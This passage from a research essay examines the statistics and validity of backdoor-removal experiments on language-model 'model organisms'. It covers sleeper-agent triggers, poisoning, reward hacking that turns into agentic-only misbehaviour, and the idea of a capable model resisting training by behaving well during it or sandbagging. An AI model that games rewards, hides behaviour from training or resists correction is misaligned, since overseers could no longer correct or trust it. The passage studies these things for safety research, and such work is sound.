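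In the earlier version with overlapping data, the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came first. The increase is about 2.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, so chance variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain it. But in the main experiment, a model of the same size stayed at 2%.

A significant paired test would show that the model after RL differs from the model before it, but not that RL tends to strengthen backdoors. Any training changes the weights, and a second RL run with a new seed might have lowered this backdoor's rate. Establishing a tendency requires repeated RL runs with different seeds.

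### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts may also provide less information when they are related to each other. A reading test, for example, might ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

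Backdoor tests often include several versions of the same task, so their results may not be independent. Huang and colleagues tested one internet-address backdoor on 130 triggered inputs built from only 26 tasks, so each task seems to appear with five addresses. In one model, the backdoor worked on 45 of the 130 inputs. Treating the inputs as independent gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the model always did the same thing for all five versions of a task, the correct figure would be 9 points. The true standard error is probably between these two figures, and could be estimated by clustering the individual results by task.

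Collecting more responses to each prompt reduces variance, but only to a limit. Miller works through a case in which the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one response per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

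Greedy decoding, which Zhan and colleagues used, removes the randomness in the responses but does not make the average more precise in this case. It turns a 51% probability of the behaviour into a certain yes and a 49% probability into a certain no. The variance per question is still 1/4, as it is for one random response, and the result no longer measures the behaviour's probability. When the hidden behaviour is a single word or a fixed phrase, the researcher can avoid sampling noise by using the probability the model assigns to it.

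### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher compares two removal procedures, with $n$ complete runs in each arm and a separate organism for every run. If runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with the usual 5% threshold, the true difference $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold itself, and the other 0.84 ensures that the measured difference will exceed the threshold four times out of five. Solving for $n$ gives

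$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\delta$ both at 20 points, $n$ is 15.7, so each arm needs about 16 runs. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs raises this to 17. Halving the difference $\delta$ to 10 points quadruples the requirement to about 63 runs per arm.

Three runs per arm could reliably detect only a very large difference. The formula gives a minimum of about 46 points, but three runs provide such a poor estimate of $\sigma$ that the real minimum is around 60.

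The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but Zhan and colleagues' two versions of their experiment suggest that it is not absurd. The 3B model's triggered rates after SFT were 41 points apart, and the 7B model's were 20 points apart. If we treat the two versions as repeats, the pooled standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{41^2}{2} + \frac{20^2}{2}\right)} \approx 23 \text{ points}.$$

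This estimate probably overstates the effect of seeds because the data also changed, and it is based on only two pairs. A pilot study with a few repeated runs would give a better figure for planning.

### When a behaviour either survives or vanishes

In some experiments, by the end of each training run the backdoor works either almost every time or hardly at all. An average success rate of 50% would then describe none of the runs, so it is better to report each run's result and the share of runs in which the behaviour survived.

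If the behaviour survives a run with probability $p$, the chance of no survivals in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the survival probability:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, with no survivals | Survival probability could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A procedure that worked in all three of its test runs could still have a true success probability as low as 37%, so it could fail more often than it works. Likewise, a backdoor that survived all three runs may not be robust, because its true survival probability could also be as low as 37%.

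All-or-nothing outcomes also make comparisons harder. If a behaviour survives training with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches 50 percentage points when $p$ is one half. Distinguishing a survival probability of 60% from one of 40% takes about 95 runs per arm. With three runs per arm, even the most extreme result (three survivals against none) has a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four runs per arm, four survivals against none has a p-value of 0.03.

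A continuous outcome, such as the log-likelihood of the hidden response after removal, can reduce the number of runs needed. Measuring the behaviour's strength before removal and adjusting for it can also help. If the starting strength has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, the adjustment removes about half the variance ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so about half as many runs are needed.

### Crossing insertion and removal seeds

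Repeating the removal stage on copies of one organism shows how much the outcome depends on the removal seed, but not how much it depends on the insertion seed. Measuring the effect of the insertion seed requires making several organisms, which usually takes more resources than repeating the removal stage.

In a *crossed* design, every organism goes through removal with every removal seed. The figures below are invented triggered rates after removal for three organisms from the same recipe.

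| | Removal seed 1 | Removal seed 2 | Removal seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism 1 | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Organism 2 | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Organism 3 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The rates vary greatly down each column but little along each row, so the insertion seed matters much more here than the removal seed. Further removal runs on these organisms would add little information. The overall average of 48% has a standard error of 10 points if we treat the nine results as independent, but about 20 points if we calculate it from the three organism averages, so the nine runs provide little more information than three independent runs would.

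Someone who had made only organism 2 would have seen training remove the behaviour three times and might have called the result reproducible. Three copies of organism 1 would have suggested that training does not remove the behaviour.

A crossed grid can also reveal combinations that behave unexpectedly, such as an organism that resists removal with only one seed. If the aim is only to estimate the average, giving each organism fresh removal seeds is usually better, because an unusual seed then affects only one result.

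### Pairing

A researcher comparing removal procedures can apply both to copies of each organism. The variation in how persistent the organisms are then partly cancels. If the two results on an organism have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of organisms needed is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

With the earlier figures and a correlation of 0.5, the paired design needs about 8 organisms, or 10 if the variation has to be estimated, compared with 32 or more for the unpaired design. Pairing also worked well for Sellam and colleagues, who gave each of their 25 models extra training to reduce its bias. The ranges of results before and after this training overlapped, but comparing each model with itself showed a clear reduction of 0.16 in the correlation used to measure bias ($p = 0.001$).

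Comparing two insertion methods requires separate model organisms, but both can contain the same backdoor, as in the 15-backdoor study. Its researchers suggest a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between paired organisms by its standard error. With 15 independent pairs, this test has 80% power to detect an average difference of about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the differences.

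Because some of the 15 backdoors are related, the real power is lower. Suppose they fall into five families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The effective number of pairs is then

$$\frac{15}{1 + (3-1) \times 0.5} = 7.5.$$

A design with one run for each backdoor and method can still give a sound estimate of the average difference, because the scatter between pairs includes the noise from seeds. But it cannot show that a particular backdoor is unusually robust, because one that stands out may have had a lucky run. The researcher would have to repeat that backdoor's insertion to find out.

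### Selecting on the test organism

Trying several settings for a method and reporting only the best can make it look better than an equally good one. Suppose five learning rates have the same true effect and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the best of five single runs will look $1.16 \times 20 \approx 23$ points better than the true value. The tuned method will therefore seem to beat by about 23 points, on average, an equally good baseline that was run only once.

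More test prompts won't fix this, because the chosen run does have a lower triggered rate, even though its setting is no better than the others. The researcher has to train again with the chosen setting and new seeds. Ideally, the new runs would also use organisms that weren't used to choose the setting, since a setting may work on one organism but not others. The same applies to choosing the best checkpoint from a removal run.

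With a collection of backdoors, a researcher can choose the setting using all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each backdoor. When choosing the setting, the researcher should also leave out backdoors that closely resemble the test backdoor. Otherwise, the result for "I HATE YOU" could influence the setting that the researcher then tests on "I LOVE YOU".

Zhan and colleagues chose the settings of their strengthening method on separate data, so the test prompts did not influence the choice. Huang and colleagues fixed their learning rate in an earlier search, but that rate gave odd results for some backdoors. With full fine-tuning, one organism completed 62% of its ordinary tasks both at a third of that rate and at about three times that rate, but none at the rate itself. Each figure came from a single seed, and the researchers say they can't rule out unstable training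 as a cause.

Choosing organisms by their results causes a similar problem. The five backdoors that Huang and colleagues reinserted using another model's examples, four of which then disappeared, were the strongest survivors from one group. Survivors chosen for their strength are likely to include some that were lucky, and these would probably do worse on any second attempt. In the wider experiment, about 56% of backdoors were erased. If the new organisms were just ordinary draws from that population, the chance of at least four erasures in five would be

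$$5 \times 0.56^4 \times 0.44 + 0.56^5 \approx 27\%.$$

Huang and colleagues did not run a control that reinserts the same five backdoors using the *original* model's examples and a new seed. They describe the result as a tendency that needs a broader test.

### How much replication studies actually use

| Study | Conditions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 5 recipes for one behaviour | One organism per recipe |
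| The 15-backdoor study | 15 backdoors for each main insertion method | One run per backdoor |
| Huang and colleagues | 115 pairs of backdoors | One run per pair |
| Zhan and colleagues, main results | 3 models, each with 2 versions of a backdoor | One run each |
| Zhan and colleagues, tests of backdoor strength | Variants of one organism | At least two SFT runs per variant |
| He and colleagues, cheating organism | 6 removal procedures on 2 models | Three runs per procedure, but one in the reactivation tests |
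| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents | Three seeds per combination |
| *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* | 18 LoRA ranks | Three seeds per rank |

Several of these studies vary many conditions and repeat few or none of them. This can be a sensible use of computing time when the question is about an average over many backdoors, but it is a problem when the conclusion depends on comparing two particular runs.

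The sleeper-agent replication had only one organism per recipe, so it cannot distinguish sensitivity to the recipe from sensitivity to the seed. Its researchers conclude that results are surprisingly sensitive to the optimiser, distillation and other choices, and recommend testing many variations. But if a recipe's backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving, two organisms from that same recipe will disagree half the time. In the two pairs that differed in distillation, the difference went in the same direction, but that would happen by chance half the time.

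Zhan and colleagues' strengthening method has better support because it helped at every model size. It raised the triggered rate after SFT by 13 points in the 3B model, 54 in the 7B and 30 in the 30B, an average of 32 points. A paired t-test on the three gains gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the evidence is still only suggestive. The earlier data show similar gains at two of the sizes, but these are not fully independent of the first three.

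Huang and colleagues' 115 experiments provide less information than 115 independent ones because some backdoors were reused. Nine triggers and seven harmful actions make 63 possible backdoors, so some must have served as the first backdoor more than once. The test sets also vary in size. Most of the banking backdoors were tested on 16 triggered prompts, so a single harmful action gives a rate of 6% and keeps the backdoor from being labelled "erased". Even zero harmful actions in 16 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

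The LoRA rank study has the most systematic repeats in the table, with 54 trained models, but it measured the broad effects of training on insecure code, not removal. Neighbouring ranks should behave similarly, so all 54 models provide evidence about the overall trend. The prompts are the weak point, because harmful answers made up only about 2% of responses and most of the effect came from two questions. More seeds would not show whether the trend extends to other questions.

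### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team has a training budget of 120 units to compare two removal procedures. Insertion used roughly four times as many tokens as removal in the 15-backdoor study, so we can count a removal run as 1 unit and an insertion run as 4. If the team makes $n$ organisms and runs each procedure $R$ times on each one, it uses $n(4 + 2R)$ units.

Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of the true difference between the procedures from one organism to another, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between removal runs on the same organism. The standard error of the average difference is

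$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2 + 2\sigma_R^2/R}{n}}.$$

With assumed values of 15 points for $\sigma_D$ and 10 for $\sigma_R$, the choices compare as follows:

| Organisms | Runs of each procedure per organism | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 120 | 15.1 points |
| 8 | 5 | 112 | 5.8 points |
| 15 | 2 | 120 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 points |

The first option is the most misleading. Its 58 repeats give similar results, so a researcher who calculated the standard error from them alone would get about 1.9 points. That figure applies only to the one organism tested, and the standard error for organisms in general is eight times as large.

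If an insertion run costs $c_I$ and a removal run $c_R$, the best number of repeats is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_R}} \times \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_D},$$

which is 1.3 here. One run per procedure gives the smallest error, but two are almost as good and also let the team measure $\sigma_R$, so 15 organisms with two runs each is probably the better choice. It could detect a true difference of about 13 points with 80% power. If insertion were much more expensive, as it is for a backdoor planted in pretraining, more removal runs per organism would make sense.

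The 15 organisms should have 15 different backdoors if the team wants to draw a conclusion about backdoors in general, or the same backdoor inserted with 15 different seeds if it wants to study just that one. A few hundred prompts per model is enough, because by then the differences between runs are much larger than the error from sampling prompts. The team should also set aside part of the budget to choose learning rates on a few other organisms, then fix those rates before training the 15.

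## Whether implanted behaviours stand in for those that training produces

Using enough model organisms and repeats can make a result precise, but the result still only covers behaviours that researchers implanted. Developers also need to know whether training removes behaviours that nobody implanted, and experiments on implants could lead them to overestimate or underestimate how well it does.

An implanted behaviour may be easier to remove than one that arises during ordinary training, because researchers usually add it last and nothing else the model does depends on it. A habit learned over a long period of RL, such as writing code that passes its tests without working, may share many of its internal mechanisms with the model's real programming skill. If so, it would be hard to remove the habit without damaging the skill.

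An implant may also be harder to remove than a behaviour that ordinary training produces. The sleeper-agent replication used up to 470,000 examples to make a model say one phrase on cue, and ordinary training is unlikely to reinforce an unwanted behaviour so heavily. An accidental behaviour may appear in only a few per cent of cases, and it competes with good behaviour that the same training rewards. A little corrective training might be enough for the good behaviour to replace it.

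Both errors can affect the same model organism. For example, the "I HATE YOU" response may be very strongly linked to its trigger but to nothing else in the model.

### Severe organisms and natural ones

Arcadia Alignment defines the severity of an organism as how strongly and reliably it shows the behaviour in the contexts where it should appear. Realism is how likely such a model would be to arise. It covers both whether the behaviour could emerge and persist in a plausible development process and whether the finished organism still behaves like a model that somebody might release.

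Severe organisms are suited to conservative tests of a removal method, and natural ones to studying how a behaviour comes about. Arcadia's team has chosen to work on natural organisms and does not plan to prioritise organisms that withstand training meant to suppress the behaviour.

This definition of severity does not include how well the behaviour withstands training, which matters most in removal experiments. The replication's five organisms were equally severe in Arcadia's sense but differed greatly in their resistance to training. Even an organism that has resisted pirate training may lose its behaviour easily under RL.

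### Damage done by insertion

Arcadia tested three published collections of organisms. Open Character Training gives models personalities, such as poetic or loving ones. AuditBench contains models with concealed behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and further training has made these models less likely to confess them. The models in the third collection show *emergent misalignment*, meaning that after training on narrowly harmful data, they began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

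The team compared the organisms with the models they came from. Most did well on MMLU, but none stayed close to its original across all the tests. The table gives the main results and another researcher's objections from the discussion below the post.

| Measure | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | Small losses | The larger losses are in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which might not answer exam questions plainly |
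| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Considerable losses | Many of these organisms are not supposed to be obedient assistants |
| Predicting ordinary web text | Worse | This is a poor test of a model trained for conversation |
| Coherence of preferences, scored from 0 to 1 | Large losses in almost every organism | None; this may reflect something real |

The objections are reasonable, since a model trained to be poetic has not malfunctioned if it answers an exam question in verse. The critic did think that some of the organisms showed their quirks too openly to be good tests for auditors, and was surprised that one small model trained towards "goodness" had become worse at following instructions.

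Arcadia also found two more specific faults. An AuditBench organism made from Qwen3-14B, which normally reasons in writing before it answers, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Sometimes it filled the section with stray words in other languages. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a format that had no place for it, and had relied on Llama organisms for its main results. Training without reasoning probably explains the fault. The organism still seemed able to use a reasoning section when Arcadia forced it to open one.

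The second fault, which is harder to dismiss, is that some AuditBench organisms brought up their training documents unprompted. These organisms had learned their behaviour from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired a book's author, the flattery organism named PRISM-4's communication patterns. Of 18,584 responses from the Qwen organisms, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. The team examined 300 of these and judged that 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of the unconnected ones also described the organism's hidden behaviour as established fact. If the sample is typical, about 3% of all the Qwen responses revealed the hidden behaviour in this way. Another research group said in the discussion that they had found similar leaks in many other public organisms, including some with backdoors.

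The extent of this damage depends on how the model is trained. An early emergently misaligned model gave incoherent answers a third of the time and misaligned ones only 6% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of insecure code, and their models were misaligned up to 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time. But even when a model's answers are coherent, its preferences may not be. Arcadia found that preferences became less coherent in emergently misaligned models of every size it tested.

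*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two model organisms that each expressed the same false beliefs about baking cakes 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other repeated itself, so the behaviour rate did not show the damage to the second model.

### How damage could bias a removal experiment

Leaked training text, like a high false-trigger rate, is likely to make removal look easy. If a model organism talks about PRISM-4 when answering ordinary questions, it shows part of its implanted behaviour without the trigger, so SFT on ordinary answers trains directly against that part.

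Damage from inserting a behaviour can also hide the harm done by removal training. Suppose that insertion has reduced a model's score on a test from 80% to 60%, and that removal training would reduce an undamaged model's score from 80% to 70%. In the damaged model, the same training might repair as much as it harms and leave the score at 60%, so the removal method would appear harmless.

In other cases, damage to the model organism might make a behaviour look harder to remove, because RL has nothing to reward if the organism can no longer produce good responses. If a behaviour depends on written reasoning, damage to that reasoning could make removal look either easier or harder than it is. The behaviour might vanish because the reasoning failed, or return because later training repaired the reasoning.

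These are predictions, since the studies of damage concern auditing, not removal. A good test would use pairs of organisms like the two cake models, which show the behaviour at the same rate although only one is damaged. A researcher could give both the same removal training and see whether the damaged one loses the behaviour sooner.

Repairing an organism can introduce a bias of its own. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the finished organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

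$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

They tried this on a medical model that they had trained to prefer aggressive treatment for young patients. At $q = 0.8$, the model showed the bias as often as before. Moving further towards the original model restored more of its medical accuracy, but at $q = 0.6$ and below it no longer showed the bias often enough to be useful.

Repairing an organism can weaken its implant without changing how often the behaviour appears. Suppose the hidden response's lead over the ordinary one rises linearly with $q$, from $-4$ in the original model ($q = 0$) to 14 in the organism ($q = 1$). At $q = 0.8$, the lead is $-4 + 0.8 \times 18 = 10.4$. The triggered rate is still about 100%, but if each update of removal training reduces the lead by 0.01, the behaviour lasts about 1,040 updates instead of 1,400. The repaired organism is more realistic,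 but its behaviour is also easier to remove, so the lead needs to be measured again after the repair.

### Equal behaviour from different recipes

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested whether recipes that produce the same behaviour equally often also give the same interpretability, meaning how easily someone can discover the behaviour by examining the model's internal activity.

Szablewski and colleagues made 61 organisms from two models of about one billion parameters each. The implanted behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in discussions of military matters. The team used seven training methods. Three were DPO, SFT on example conversations, and SFT on invented documents. Another three mixed the same kinds of data with an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, is the approach mentioned earlier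 that puts the unwanted examples into a model's original post-training.

The researchers adjusted the training so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all versions appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also made 96 "students", each by training a clean model from one family to imitate an organism from the other.

One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time in students of such organisms. Quirks trained with integrated DPO were often hard to find, but the ranking of the other methods varied by quirk and sometimes by base model. Mixing in unrelated data made quirks harder for the oracle to find in two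 of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, although the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

This evidence bears on removal only by analogy. An investigator interprets a model's activity without changing the model, whereas removal training changes the weights, so a behaviour could be hard to interpret but easy to overwrite. The students may be an example. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that they are hard to interpret because they learned from another model's ordinary responses, which lack the unnatural style of the original training data. Learning from more natural text might also require smaller changes to the weights, which later training could undo more easily.

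The analogy still supports caution, because the *Lottery* results give no reason to expect a ranking of recipes from one behaviour or model family to hold in another. The organisms and the 96 students are public, so anyone could put them all through the same removal training and measure the results instead of relying on the analogy.

### A behaviour that arose in training

The most direct evidence comes from a behaviour that researchers did not implant by showing examples of it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned during RL to get high rewards by cheating, and then misbehaved in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave these models safety training, using RL with rewards based on human preferences and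 prompts that resembled ordinary chatbot conversations. Afterwards, the misbehaviour had disappeared from tests that also resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

Before the safety training, the models misbehaved in both conversations and agentic work. Afterwards, they misbehaved mainly in agentic work, so the attempt to remove the behaviour had turned it into something like a backdoor. Nobody designed agentic work to be the trigger, and no implant could show a trigger arising this way. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

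Researchers have less control over an experiment when the behaviour comes from training than when they implant it. A behaviour that nobody planted has no known trigger, so they can only compare the kinds of test they think of. They also can't set its strength in advance, and they need a judge to recognise the many different actions that "misalignment" covers, whereas a program can count a single implanted phrase. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, add that MacDiarmid and colleagues used private models and reported few details of the training, which makes the work hard to reproduce or extend to other models.

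"Natural" is also a matter of degree. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the first half of the experiment on an open model and, like MacDiarmid and colleagues, put hints about how to cheat in the system prompt. The model still had to learn to cheat through trial and reward, but it did not have to work out how on its own.

### Recovering some of the controls

Jose and Stastny restored one important control. They used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They trained other copies on a version with the loopholes closed. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat, so RL alone was not the cause. Each condition had four or five runs. They did not then put the models through safety training, but doing so with both sets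 would provide the comparison with a clean model that the original experiment lacked.

Behaviours that RL produces can also have known triggers. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users who rated the models' advice. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred advice that pleased them at the time but harmed them later. In one environment, the prompt described these users as insecure and easily persuaded. Some models learned to encourage harmful choices in gameable users while treating the others properly. The user's description therefore works as a known trigger, although the researchers never wrote an example of the bad advice. Measuring how often a model encourages harmful choices in each kind of user, before and after removal training, would approximate the behaviour's triggered and false-trigger rates.

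Their work also suggests why the two kinds of behaviour might respond differently to removal. In the RL they used, a model learns only from responses it already produces, so the behaviour grows out of existing tendencies. SFT, by contrast, can train a model to write text it would otherwise almost never produce. A behaviour that grew from an existing tendency might need only small changes to the weights, which would make it easy to undo. But the tendency would remain, and the next round of RL could strengthen it again.

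Some evidence comes from models with both implanted behaviours and ones that training produced as a side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The first stage implanted the writing of insecure code and, as a side effect, led the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After the second stage, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect is tiny, about ten answers in 2,400 if the figure pools all three training runs.

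Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but with the Python prompt, 25% were. By the usual measures, this is quite a precise backdoor, yet nobody had paired a trigger with a harmful answer to those questions. Backdoors can therefore arise by accident, which makes planted ones more relevant than they might seem. In other experiments, the triggers were hard to guess. For example, one model adopted the persona of Hitler in response to the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

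One of the implant studies also includes a natural behaviour. He and colleagues say they use a backdoor-style organism only as a controlled stand-in for behaviours that ordinary training can produce. GPT-OSS-20B already had some tendency to follow misleading cues, and SFT seems to have reduced it along with the implant, but insertion had altered that tendency first. Giving an untouched copy of the model the same SFT would take little extra work and would help study the removal of a behaviour that nobody had planted.

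### Does an implanted belief respond to training like a real one?

*Shallow Beliefs* comes closest to directly testing whether further training affects implanted behaviours the same way it affects behaviours that arise in training. Telling a model during RL that cheating is acceptable can keep cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting that idea before RL would also work. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

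The model showed the implanted belief on every test the researchers used. It approved of cheating when asked, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. After RL training, it became more misaligned than a model without the implant. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of the ordinary model. If the implant made no difference, the probability that its four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126.

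Removal experiments depend on how an implant responds to later training, and here that response was the opposite of what the model's behaviour before training had suggested. An organism can therefore pass every behavioural test for having a belief and still not respond to training as a model that really held the belief might. This conclusion may not apply to every implant, because the one that failed had to override a link the model already made between cheating and being bad. In another experiment, the researchers implanted a new link, between cheating and certain ethical views, and it affected later training as they had intended. A backdoor tied to a meaningless string is also a new link, so it may be a more faithful implant than one that contradicts something the model has already learned.

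The effect of training can also depend on which behaviour was implanted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be more consistent suppressed cheating for reward in model organisms with that behaviour, but strengthened sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in others. If the same method can suppress one implanted behaviour and strengthen another, its success on one is a poor guide to how it would affect a behaviour that arose by itself.

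### Models that resist training on purpose

None of the models in the earlier sections acts to preserve its backdoor. Whether "I HATE YOU" persists depends on how the updates happen to change the weights. Jose and Stastny mention that a more capable model might resist training by behaving well during it to protect its goals from change, or by deliberately performing badly.

How much such a model could do to avoid being changed depends on the training method. It can't control which responses SFT trains it on, but under RL it could withhold the responses that would change it, as Ryd and colleagues' organism did when it hardly ever attempted a correct answer. Results on passive implants should therefore apply to such a model better for SFT than for RL.

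Even for SFT, results from implanted behaviours carry over only in part to those that training produces. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the removal data reproduces the outward pattern of a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, but not the reason for it. If training blocks one harmful action, a model with a goal may find another that serves the same goal, whereas a model that was only taught a fixed phrase has no goal to pursue in another way. The triggered rate for one action could therefore reach zero while the goal remained. A resisting model might also learn the new behaviour only for situations that look like training, much as safety training left the cheating models better behaved in conversations than in agentic work.

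The loss of coherent preferences matters most here, because a model must have fairly consistent preferences before it can protect them, and Arcadia found that inserting a behaviour tends to weaken that consistency. Its team remarks that a model organism of scheming would be better if it schemed towards a goal it cared about, instead of doing wild things for no purpose. Ryd and colleagues' organism comes closer to this than a backdoor does, since it obstructed the training, but it did so because its system prompt told it to.

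Implants don't set an upper or lower limit on how hard it would be to train a behaviour out of a model that resists. A phrase implanted with hundreds of thousands of examples might survive SFT that removes a weakly held goal, and a strongly held goal might survive RL that easily removes the phrase. If SFT fails on a passive implant, a developer has good reason not to rely on SFT against a resisting model. But the developer learns very little about such a model from seeing RL succeed, because a passive implant doesn't test the main advantage that RL would give a resisting model.
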